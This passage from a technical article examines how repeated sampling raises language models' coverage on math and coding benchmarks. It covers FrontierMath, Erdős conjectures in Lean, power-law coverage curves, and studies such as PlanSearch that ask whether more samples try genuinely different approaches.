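The models in these experiments are now old, and recent ones do much more work within a single attempt. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished problems written by mathematicians, gives a better picture of recent models. Guessing rarely succeeds on these problems because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 of the problems and also analysed 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web.

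| Runs | GPT-5, coverage | ChatGPT Agent, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

More runs still help, but each doubling adds less. For GPT-5, the second run raised coverage by 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 runs to 32 raised it by only 1.5. The formula that fitted many of the older models doesn't describe this well. Under that formula, each doubling should bring ln c closer to zero by the same proportion, but for GPT-5 that proportion fell from 14% at the first doubling to 4% at the fifth, with more than half of the problems still unsolved.

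Epoch AI extrapolated this decline and estimated that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%, although it couldn't rule out very slow growth without a limit. As a check, it picked ten unsolved problems and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

That is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems. No other model had solved the ten problems either, so they were probably among the hardest. A hundred attempts can also easily miss a small success rate. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so the model needs 709 samples for an even chance of solving the problem at least once. If all ten problems were like this, there would be a 38% chance that all 1,000 attempts failed.

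Adding other models raised the total less than one might expect. Epoch AI pooled its GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent runs with dozens of others, from several developers, and found at least one correct answer for 57% of the problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it can search the web and some problems depend on obscure published results. With a generous allowance for further runs, Epoch AI estimated that all these models together could solve at most 70% of the problems.

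Errors in the benchmark may account for part of that limit. The estimate allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, but in June 2026 the group released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong no matter how many samples are drawn. How far this lowered the 2025 curves depends on how many of the corrections changed an answer rather than only clarifying a question.

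The limit applied only to the models of 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in a single run on the corrected problems. That is 17 points more than Epoch AI thought all the earlier models could reach together, although the corrections make the two figures hard to compare exactly.

On Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, new models quickly come to solve reliably the problems that earlier models solved only occasionally. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Models tested before GPT-5.2 Pro had together solved 13 problems at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, 11 from those 13 and four that no earlier model had solved.

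With more samples, a model could also solve as many problems as a stronger version of itself. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of Tier 4 problems, the same share as the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. One of the ten runs solved a problem that no previous model had solved.

By September 2026, models had almost nothing left to gain on FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98%. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra also solved the last problem no AI had solved before. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. This apparent change of approach came with a new model, not from more samples of an old one.

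Recent models may also gain less from new attempts because they can try different approaches within a single attempt. Epoch AI now lets a model use up to a million tokens per problem and run Python code as it works. In the prompt, Epoch advises the model to think about different approaches and to consider another one if its answer fails a check. A single sample can include several tries that would have counted as separate samples in the 2024 experiments.

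### Open problems in Lean

Repeated attempts still find new solutions to problems that current models usually fail to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures from Paul Erdős's collected problems, all open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a lucky guess could not count as a solution. With one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

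Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, and the total rose to five.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture #1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. A single attempt at each might well have failed to solve #1, #548 and #571. But Adamczewski and Bloom also raised the budget and varied the agent's set-up, so the extra attempts were not plain resamples. Every solution to these three conjectures cost more than $300, while Astra solved #74 and #126 every time for less. Longer attempts may therefore have mattered more than additional ones.

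All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original single-attempt run. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five at each, and none succeeded. That is too few attempts per conjecture to tell whether a problem is hopeless or just difficult. If Astra had a 20% chance of settling a conjecture on each attempt, three attempts would all fail about half the time.

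After a first look at the repeated solutions, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments, that the four proofs of #126 also contain three, and that the two disproofs of #1 are essentially the same. So Astra can reach the same result in different ways, although the changes to its set-up may account for some of the variety. The different arguments did not raise coverage on #74 and #126, because every attempt at those conjectures succeeded.

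## Does rising coverage show that the model is trying different approaches?

Coverage can rise steeply even if every sample uses the same approach. Under plain resampling, a model with success rate p on a problem solves it at least once in k samples with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula depends on the model only through p, so two models with the same p on a problem have the same coverage curve, regardless of why their samples succeed or fail.

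### Two models with the same curve

A sample succeeds if it takes an approach that can work and then executes it correctly. Number the possible approaches to a problem from 1 to m, including the hopeless ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a sample takes approach 1, and e₁ the chance that a sample taking approach 1 is correct, and so on for the others. Then

p = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + q_m·e_m

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum for programs, with sketches (short plain-language descriptions of a solution) in place of approaches. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) reduces the sum to two factors for olympiad proofs, the chance of finding a workable strategy and the chance of completing the proof from there.

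Very different models can have the same success rate p. Suppose Model A has only one approach to a problem and executes it correctly 10% of the time. Model B picks evenly among ten approaches, of which one always works and nine never do. Both have p = 0.1.

| How the samples are drawn | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 10% | 10% |
| 10 samples, plain resampling | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| 20 samples, plain resampling | 87.8% | 87.8% |
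| 20 samples, all using one randomly chosen approach | 87.8% | 10% on average |
| 10 samples, one for each of B's approaches | not applicable | 100% |

Under plain resampling, counting successes cannot distinguish the models. Both average two correct samples out of 20, and both have the same chance of producing any given number of correct samples.

Reading the correct samples wouldn't help either, because all of B's correct samples use its one working approach. Lee and colleagues define approach-level diversity as variation among correct solutions, so by their definition neither model has any on this problem. B's 20 samples would try 8.8 of the ten approaches on average, but someone would have to read the wrong answers to see that variety.

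### Holding the approach fixed

An experiment can separate the two models by choosing one approach, putting it in the prompt and resampling with that prompt. If the experimenter picks approaches as often as the model itself would, the average coverage is

q₁[1 − (1 − e₁)^k] + … + q_m[1 − (1 − e_m)^k]

Model A's coverage doesn't change. Model B gets the working approach one time in ten, in which case all its samples succeed, and otherwise they all fail. Its coverage therefore averages 10% however many samples it draws. So B's entire gain from plain resampling, 77.8 percentage points at 20 samples, comes from switching between approaches, while A's equal gain comes from having more chances to execute an approach correctly.

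Most real cases should fall between these two. Coverage with a fixed approach is never higher than coverage with plain resampling, and with two or more samples they are equal only if every approach the model uses has the same chance of success. The difference is the coverage gained by switching approaches.

Wang and colleagues reason that if the idea decides the outcome, samples given the same sketch should nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. They report this pattern for coding problems. Each of Model B's sketches would always succeed or always fail, while Model A's one sketch would succeed 10% of the time.

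However, the result depends on how much detail the sketch contains. A sketch for the prime-number exercise that Codex attempted could be just "use trial division", or it could also include "and remember that 1 is not prime". With the longer version, the mistake that spoiled four of Codex's programs counts as part of the approach instead of a slip in execution. If a sketch contained the whole program, every success rate would be close to 0% or 100%, and every model would look like Model B.

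Hasan and colleagues gave several models a verified sketch of at most 25 words for each of 57 olympiad problems, three times per problem, for a total of 171 runs per model. GPT-5.5 completed an acceptable proof within its first 200,000 output tokens in 162 runs, so execution rarely held it back once it had a workable idea. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 113 runs, and in 153 when it could keep revising for up to eight times as long.

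These sketches came from reference solutions, so the experiment measures how well a model executes an approach that works, not how well it does with approaches it would choose itself. Hasan and colleagues estimate how often a model finds a workable strategy by dividing its success rate without the sketch by its success rate with it. Like the estimate for *Mocha and Math* in the AlphaCode experiments, this estimate assumes that a model executes a strategy equally well whether it found the strategy itself or was given it.

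Hasan and colleagues also point out that models with equal success rates can gain different amounts from extra computation. This is consistent with the formula because they compare longer attempts as well as additional ones. Suppose two models each solve a problem 10% of the time within a fixed budget. The first finds a workable strategy 10% of the time and always finishes the proof immediately. The second finds one 20% of the time, finishes half of those proofs within the budget, and would finish the other half with a second budget. Two fresh samples give each model a 19% chance. A single attempt of double length also gives the first model 19%, but it gives the second 28%, because the second model can complete a proof that a fresh sample would discard.

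Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. For long attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, a forecast from the unaided success rate alone was typically off by 7.2 solved runs out of 171, and including the measured execution rates reduced the error to 3.7. GPT-5.5 almost always executed the sketches within the first budget, and for it the forecast without execution rates was slightly better than the one with them, with an error of 2.4 against 3.0.

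### Spreading the samples over approaches

Another experiment is to list the approaches and give each one its own sample. Ten samples are then certain to solve Model B's problem. Ten plain samples reach only 65.1%, because some of them repeat an approach. They try 6.5 different approaches on average, and 34.9% of the time they miss the one that works. Model A gains nothing, since it has only one approach to sample. These samples no longer share a single success rate, so the chance of at least one success becomes

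1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_m)

Model B picks evenly among strategies, but real models often use one strategy far more than the others. In *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 500 samples from GPT-4o-mini for each of several problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and had a stronger model group them by strategy. On every problem they examined, the most common strategy accounted for more samples than all the others combined, and often more than twice as many.

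Plain resampling is a slow way to reach an approach that the model rarely chooses. If a model takes an approach in 1% of samples, the chance that k samples all miss it is 0.99^k, so it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of trying the approach even once. If the model carries out the approach correctly half the time, a 95% chance of a correct solution by this route takes about 600 samples. With the approach written in the prompt, five samples are enough for the same chance. Someone with 20 candidate approaches and no idea which was right could give each of them five samples and use only 100.

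Spreading samples across approaches can also make things worse. Suppose Model C takes a sound approach in 91% of samples and executes it correctly in 10% of those, while its other samples are split evenly among nine approaches that cannot work. Ten plain samples solve the problem 61.5% of the time. Giving each approach one sample lowers this to 10%, because nine of the ten samples are wasted. Testing with the approach held fixed would have revealed this risk. Success with 20 samples would still average 79.9%, compared with 85.2% for plain resampling, which shows that most of Model C's gain comes from repeated attempts at execution.

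Wu and colleagues prove that shifting samples from approaches with high error rates to approaches with lower ones cannot raise a model's average error rate. Spreading samples evenly therefore makes the average sample worse when the model already favours its more reliable approaches. Their own method divides the samples evenly, then discards the approaches whose samples disagree most about the final answer, on the theory that these are harder to execute.

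The theorem is about the average sample, though, and coverage needs only one success. Spreading raised Model B's coverage from 65.1% to 100% without improving its average sample. If spreading doesn't help in a real experiment, the approaches may still matter. The list may have been full of bad ones, or avoiding repeats may have helped too little to make up for using less reliable approaches.

### What "independent" means here

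In plain resampling, the samples are independent given the model and the prompt, but they share the model's weaknesses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43 in one school mathematics question. The Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved none of the programming contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Independent samples can all fail in this way simply because each one's chance of success is zero or very small.

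The same distinction came up earlier in work on safety-critical systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that even if the versions are an independent random sample of what programmers would write, they tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for programmers in general. The vote therefore protects less than one might hope. They proved that failures are independent overall only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure.

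For a language model, the problems correspond to the inputs. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on half the problems in a benchmark and 0.1 on the other half. A single sample fails 50% of the time on average. Two samples on the same problem both fail 1% of the time on the easy problems and 81% of the time on the hard ones, for an average of 41%. This is higher than the 25% expected if failures were independent across the benchmark, because when the first sample fails, the problem is probably one of the hard ones.

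Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for a different kind of dependence, in which a model has good and bad passes through a benchmark. Models with up to 8 billion parameters answered the same questions 30 to 100 times. In 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed (the number that determines the random draws), Ali found no sign that the model tended to get different questions right or wrong on the same passes. Such patterns did appear when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. The test could easily have missed a pattern confined to a handful of questions, but it supports treating separately seeded samples as independent draws.

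### Why average coverage follows a power law

The mixture of easy and hard problems also explains the shape of the coverage curves. If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, every extra sample multiplies the chance that all of them fail by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. If p were 0.5 for every problem, ten samples would leave about one problem in a thousand unsolved, and twenty would leave about one in a million. Average coverage often improves far more slowly than this. It roughly follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in samples divides the unsolved share by the same factor.

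Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed the 10,000 samples that Brown and colleagues had drawn from Pythia models for each of 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more samples, while the average across problems followed a power law. Their explanation is that the easy problems are soon solved, so the remaining failures come increasingly from problems where each sample has a very small chance of success.

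The simplest example is a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k samples all fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = [−(1 − p)^(k+1) / (k + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(k + 1)

The average failure rate is 1 in 10 after nine samples, 1 in 100 after 99, and 1 in 1,000 after 999. This average does not fall exponentially, even though the failure rate on each problem in the benchmark does.

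The power law depends entirely on the problems that the model almost never solves. With 99 samples, the hardest 1% of problems, those with a per-sample success rate p below 0.01, account for 63% of the remaining failures, and the hardest 5% account for more than 99%. If the success rates were spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 instead, the average failure rate after 99 samples would be about 3 in 10 million.

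Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Let f(p) be the density of success rates, meaning how thickly the problems are spread around each value of p. If f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1) when p is close to zero, for positive constants C and b, then for large k

average failure ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

Here Γ(b) is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and is constant for a given b. The even spread has C = 1 and b = 1, which gives 1/k, nearly the same as 1/(k + 1). With a smaller b, more problems are crowded near zero and coverage improves more slowly.

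*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Replacing p with z/k takes a factor of k^(−b) out of the integral and leaves a remainder that doesn't depend on k. So after k samples, the integral depends mainly on problems with p around 1/k, and b determines how quickly their number shrinks as k grows.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies that the success rates are distributed this way near zero. If very small success rates are rare enough, failure falls faster than any power law.

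The formula that Brown and colleagues fitted uses −ln c, where c is coverage, instead of the failure rate 1 − c. The two are almost equal when coverage is close to 100%. For the Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted values of b from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. Halving −ln c would therefore take about 36 times as many samples with the smallest and 6.5 times as many with the largest.

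A real benchmark can't follow a power law forever, because it has a finite number of problems. If the model can solve all of them, the hardest one eventually accounts for most of the remaining failure, which then falls exponentially. If p is exactly zero on some of them, coverage levels off below 100%.

The curve also depends on which problems the benchmark includes. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the distributions of difficulty that produce a power law are common because benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to report such a neat result. Adding very hard problems would flatten the curve even if the model stayed the same.

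This mathematics does not include the model's approaches. The average would follow the same power law whether all the problems in the benchmark worked as they do for Model A or they all worked as they do for Model B. The power law even fits Pythia's results on MATH, where many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) nevertheless defines diversity by how fast pass@k increases with k. By that definition, Models A and B are equally diverse, even though Model A uses only one approach.

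## In coding, do repeated samples try new ideas or rework the same one?

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested this by holding the idea fixed and resampling only the program. They used programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, all dated May to September 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

### Five sketches, 25 programs each

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write five sketches for each problem, then 25 programs from each sketch. They dropped every problem that the model always or never solved, which left 75 problems, 375 sketches and 9,375 programs. The success rates for single sketches were much closer to 0% or 100% than the rates for whole problems.

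Chance alone would not produce this pattern. A sketch that works half the time would give between 8 and 17 correct programs out of 25 in about 96% of cases, and would rarely give a number near 0 or 25. So on these problems, much of the variation in whether samples succeed comes from the sketch, which the model writes before any code. If GPT-4o-mini solves a problem 40% of the time, the more likely explanation is that some of its sketches nearly always work and the rest nearly always fail.

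Dropping the always-solved and never-solved problems makes the test fairer. A problem that the model always solves would put all five sketches at 100%, and one that it never solves would put all five at 0%, even if the choice of sketch made no difference. But the result applies only to problems that GPT-4o-mini sometimes solves, so it doesn't show what share of the benchmark depends on the idea. People most hope that thousands of samples will help on the never-solved problems, but the result doesn't show whether the model failed those for lack of an idea or because it couldn't write the program.

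Twenty-five programs are also too few to show that a sketch can't lead to a correct program, since a sketch that does so 5% of the time has a 28% chance of producing none in 25 tries.

A bigger difficulty is that different sketches can share the same approach. Two sketches can both propose dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones, and one of them can get the rule for combining the answers wrong. The solve rate would then be near 100% for one sketch and near 0% for the other, although the approach is the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that planning matters more than coding on these problems, but weaker evidence that the successful samples used a different algorithm from the failed ones.

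### A ten-token hint

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini an idea known to work. They first had the larger GPT-4o make 1,000 attempts at each problem and dropped the problems it never solved. A model then described one of the passing programs in plain language, at a chosen length, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a program from the description. Wang and colleagues call this back-translation.

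Descriptions of only about ten tokens raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate significantly, and longer ones raised it further. Ten tokens can state an idea like "sort by end time, then choose greedily", but not loop boundaries or special cases. The effect of the shortest descriptions is therefore the clearest sign in the study that GPT-4o-mini often failed to produce an idea it could have implemented. The further gain from longer descriptions is harder to interpret, since they can include details that prevent implementation mistakes.

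The AlphaCode researchers had seen a similar effect when they rewrote five problems to state the algorithm explicitly. In both cases the hint came from outside the model. GPT-4o-mini could use the idea when given it, but might not have found it in another thousand samples.

### Searching over ideas

If the idea is the bottleneck, it should help to make the samples differ in their ideas. PlanSearch, the method that Wang and colleagues built for this, works as follows:

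1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem, such as "use binary search".
2. PlanSearch forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
3. The model derives new observations from each combination, and PlanSearch combines these in the same way. Five new observations give 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 combinations, so there are now 11 × 16 = 176.
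4. For each of these, the model writes a strategy in plain language. A further prompt supposes that the strategy is wrong and asks for another, which makes 352.
5. The model turns each strategy into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then into Python.

The numbers of observations here are only an example, but real runs usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem. PlanSearch uses the observations to lead the model to ideas it would not otherwise have tried, and doesn't check whether they are true. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that the steps between the observations and the code added only a little, while a second layer of observations raised coverage when more than about 50 samples were drawn.

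They also tested a simpler method, IdeaSearch, in which the model writes a sketch without any observations, then writes a program from it. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Model | Plain, 1 sample | Plain, 200 samples | IdeaSearch, 200 | PlanSearch, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
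| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

The study's abstract compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 77.0% coverage with PlanSearch to 60.6% for plain resampling, but the 60.6% is GPT-4o's result. Claude's own coverage rose from 55.6% with plain resampling to 77.0% with PlanSearch, a gain of 21.4 percentage points rather than the 16.4 implied by the abstract. The other three models in the top four rows gained between 11.6 and 17.1 points.

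PlanSearch also improved coverage on two sets of easier Python exercises, where there was less room for improvement. On one set, GPT-4o solved 98.2% of the problems with 200 plain samples and 99.5% with PlanSearch.

For several models, a single PlanSearch program was less likely to be correct than a single plain sample, most notably for Claude on LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues attribute this to spreading samples across different ideas, which leaves the best idea with a smaller share of the programs. The drop also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that planning made every program a little better.

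### Was it the ideas or the extra thinking?

The plain samples were at a disadvantage because their prompt told the model to return only the program, so it could not reason in writing first. PlanSearch programs came after several rounds of written reasoning. That reasoning may have made some hard problems solvable, whether or not the samples differed more. This could happen even while single-sample success fell, if the extra steps made the model fail on some easy problems.

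IdeaSearch accounts for about half to four fifths of PlanSearch's gain over plain resampling on the first four models. With Claude it accounts for 14.6 of the 21.4 points. Its prompt asks for creative ideas, but the method does nothing to keep one sketch from repeating another. Wang and colleagues found IdeaSearch only "somewhat better" than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step and then writes the program in the same answer. Written reasoning therefore probably explains a fair part of the improvement.

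Comparing 200 PlanSearch programs with 200 plain samples favors PlanSearch, because each of its programs takes more tokens to generate. Averaged over the three benchmarks, a plain sample took 244 generated tokens and a PlanSearch program took 1,428, so 200 PlanSearch programs use about as many tokens as 1,170 plain samples.

Wang and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens. Plain resampling did better below about 10,000 tokens per problem, which is enough for about 41 plain samples or seven PlanSearch programs. PlanSearch was ahead from there up to about 49,000 tokens, where the plain results end at 200 samples. PlanSearch used about 286,000 tokens for the 200 programs that reached 77.0%, and plain sampling wasn't tested with that many. Its lead at equal token counts is therefore fairer evidence for PlanSearch than the 77.0%.

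### Scoring the diversity of ideas

To check whether diversity explained the gains, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge pairs of programs. The judge saw the problem, both programs and a short summary of the idea behind each, and answered whether the ideas were the same. With 40 programs per problem there are 780 pairs. The diversity score is

D = 1 − (number of pairs with the same idea) / (number of pairs)

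so D is the probability that two randomly chosen programs have different ideas. If all the programs share one idea, D is 0. If they are split evenly between two ideas, D is about 0.5, and for ten ideas it is about 0.9. A hundred programs of which 99 share one idea score only 0.02, because the rare idea appears in few pairs.

The score includes failed programs, so unlike coverage, it could distinguish Model A, which has one approach, from Model B, which has ten.

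Wang and colleagues plotted D for each combination of model and method against the relative gain from one sample to 200. The two had a strong positive correlation on all three benchmarks. This fits the claim that diverse ideas cause the gain. If PlanSearch had raised coverage without raising D, that would have counted against the claim. But diversity isn't the only difference between the points on the plot. PlanSearch also uses more reasoning and tokens than plain resampling, and the models differ from each other in many other ways.

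The study's measure of gain adds to the correlation. Relative gain divides the improvement by single-sample success, which PlanSearch often lowers. A method that goes from 40% to 75% has a relative gain of 88%, while one that goes from 30% to 75% has a relative gain of 150%, although both solve the same number of problems in the end.

The judge may also have overrated PlanSearch's diversity. Its input included a summary of each idea as well as the code, and strategies based on different observations can sound different yet lead to nearly the same program. A more convincing test would give every method the same amount of reasoning and vary only how much the ideas overlap.

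### How alike are the programs?

People find it hard to agree on whether two programs use the same algorithm, especially when the code looks very different. *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues) used a language model to group programs by algorithm. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) reports that in that paper's annotation study, human agreement fell from 0.58 to 0.25 for the pairs whose text differed most, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This vagueness affects every measurement of algorithmic diversity to some degree.

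Jangra and Muresan drew 50 plain samples from each of 24 models on 1,000 contest problems and compared the correct C++ programs with correct human ones. They trained a small model to rate the similarity of two programs, using the verdicts of larger models. They then summarised each set of programs with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of n programs. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of this table divided by n, then

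Vendi score = exp(−λ₁ ln λ₁ − λ₂ ln λ₂ − … − λₙ ln λₙ)

If all the programs are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If they form two equal-sized groups, with identical programs within each group and nothing in common between the groups, two eigenvalues are ½ and the score is 2. If no two programs have anything in common, the score is n.

Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the most diverse programs of the 24 models, with an average diversity score of 4.84. The human programs scored 14.27, even though there were fewer of them per problem. With sets of equal size, Gemini scored 4.18, which is 31% of the human score of 13.29.

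These scores are not counts of algorithms. In a small check on Python programs, pairs that did the same thing with different text had an average similarity of 0.87. By the formula above, 25 programs with that similarity between every pair would score about 2.2, even if they all used the same algorithm. The similarity ratings are also rough. Given one pair that a panel of six large models rated similar and one that it rated different, the small model would rate the first pair as more similar about 73% of the time.

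The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the human programs come from many programmers, and one person solving the same problem 25 times would probably repeat themselves. Jangra and Muresan also selected problems for which they could find two clearly different human solutions.

They also took problems whose two reference solutions belong to different broad types, such as greedy and dynamic programming, and checked whether ten programs included both types. Ten plain samples from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, included both on 28.2% of the problems, compared with 70.0% for ten other human programs. When they showed Gemma its earlier programs and asked for a fundamentally different algorithm, its share rose to 60.8%. So the model could often write the second type of solution, but plain resampling seldom produced it.

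Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 increased Gemma's Vendi score, a measure of diversity, from 3.42 to 4.58, while asking for a different algorithm increased it to 8.83.

However, the more varied programs did not solve many more problems. Gemma wrote at least two correct programs for 913 of the 1,000 problems with plain resampling and for 920 when asked for different algorithms. For Phi-4, a weaker Microsoft model with far more room to improve, the number fell from 618 to 604. One likely reason these results differ so much from PlanSearch's is that the Vendi score here covers only correct programs. A second correct algorithm raises that score but not coverage, because the first had already solved the problem.

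*Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) measured redundancy with JPlag, a tool universities use to detect plagiarism in code. It compares the structure of programs and largely ignores names and layout. After ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct programs, 200 samples from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B were very alike. The average similarity between two programs for the same problem was about 0.70 on basic Python exercises and between 0.63 and 0.66 on two sets of contest problems.

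Le Bronnec and colleagues then added a reward for samples that did not duplicate one another. On the Python exercises, average similarity fell from about 0.70 to 0.07, and coverage with 100 samples rose from 90.8% to 99.2%. On the two sets of contest problems, coverage rose from 45.6% to 47.7% and from 58.5% to 68.7%.

JPlag can't show whether new algorithms solved the extra problems. In one example from the study, a program that loops through a list to find its largest number and one that first collects the numbers have a similarity of only 0.68, although the basic idea is the same. Simple exercises also have few distinct algorithms, so most of the new variety there was probably in how the model wrote the code. Single-sample success on those exercises rose from 79.1% to 90.0%, so the average program got better too. The penalty on duplicates seems to have improved what the model learned,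 as well as making its samples more varied.

*Cast a Wider Net* (Li, Banerjee and Che, 2026) also starts from the problem that independent samples often follow nearly the same line of reasoning. Its training method is similar in spirit to PlanSearch. A planner lists several alternative approaches, and a solver tries each once.

### Models that reason before they answer

The first four models in the PlanSearch table wrote their plain samples without reasoning first. A reasoning model may already do much of this search within one sample.

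The fifth model, o1-mini, was an early OpenAI reasoning model. With 200 samples, PlanSearch solved 91.3% of the problems and plain resampling solved 90.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding one kind of search to another brings diminishing returns, and that the benchmark had become too easy to show a large difference. An easy benchmark can't be the whole explanation, because PlanSearch solved about 48% of the problems that Claude had missed in 200 plain samples, but only about 5% of those that o1-mini had missed. However, the problems o1-mini missed were probably harder, and Wang and colleagues had to change PlanSearch slightly because o1-mini often refused the original prompts.

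Wang and colleagues found that o1-mini's programs were "not very diverse" and that its relative gain from resampling was small, as their theory predicts. But o1-mini started at 69.5%, so its relative gain could not have exceeded 44% even if it had solved every problem. With 199 more plain samples, o1-mini solved 70% of the problems it had missed with one sample, compared with 26% for Claude. By that measure, o1-mini gained the most from plain resampling, despite showing little visible diversity. Its extra successes may have come from better execution, or from ideas it tried in its hidden reasoning, where the judge could not see them.

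The newer measurements don't settle this. Jangra and Muresan's plain prompt also asked only for code. Among the models whose output lengths they report, the highest median was 2,447 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning, and models that wrote more were not consistently more or less diverse. Jangra and Muresan give no lengths for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it is unclear how much it reasoned before producing its rather similar programs.

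The large advantage that PlanSearch showed in 2024 did not hold up in the only direct test on a reasoning model, but that test used an old model and a benchmark with little room for improvement. Finding the right idea may still be the hard part for reasoning models, as GPT-5.5's success with verified sketches in the olympiad experiment suggests. To test whether a current reasoning model's coding failures also depend on the sketch, researchers could repeat the experiment with 25 programs per sketch on problems the model solves only occasionally.

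## In mathematics, how many different methods appear among the samples?

Counting methods in mathematics poses the same problem as counting algorithms in code, because someone must first decide which solutions use the same method. Lee and colleagues define a method by a solution's tools, set-up and viewpoint, ignoring wording, notation and layout.

Two annotators independently applied this definition to each of 80 pairs of correct solutions, which models had written for 20 problems from the MATH benchmark. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, but annotators who guessed would have agreed on about half, because the researchers had chosen two pairs they considered the same and two they considered different for each problem. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

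People can't label thousands of solutions this way, so Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group the correct solutions to each problem by approach. With simple prompts, it tended to make too many groups, for example separating two solutions because one included a final check of the answer, so in the final prompt the researchers told it to merge doubtful cases.

GPT-5.2's verdicts matched the human labels on 68 of the 80 pairs (85%). It was reliable on the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed with each other, making only two errors. It therefore matched only 6 of the other 16, where the researchers had settled the label themselves, which is no better than chance.

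### Why wording is a poor guide

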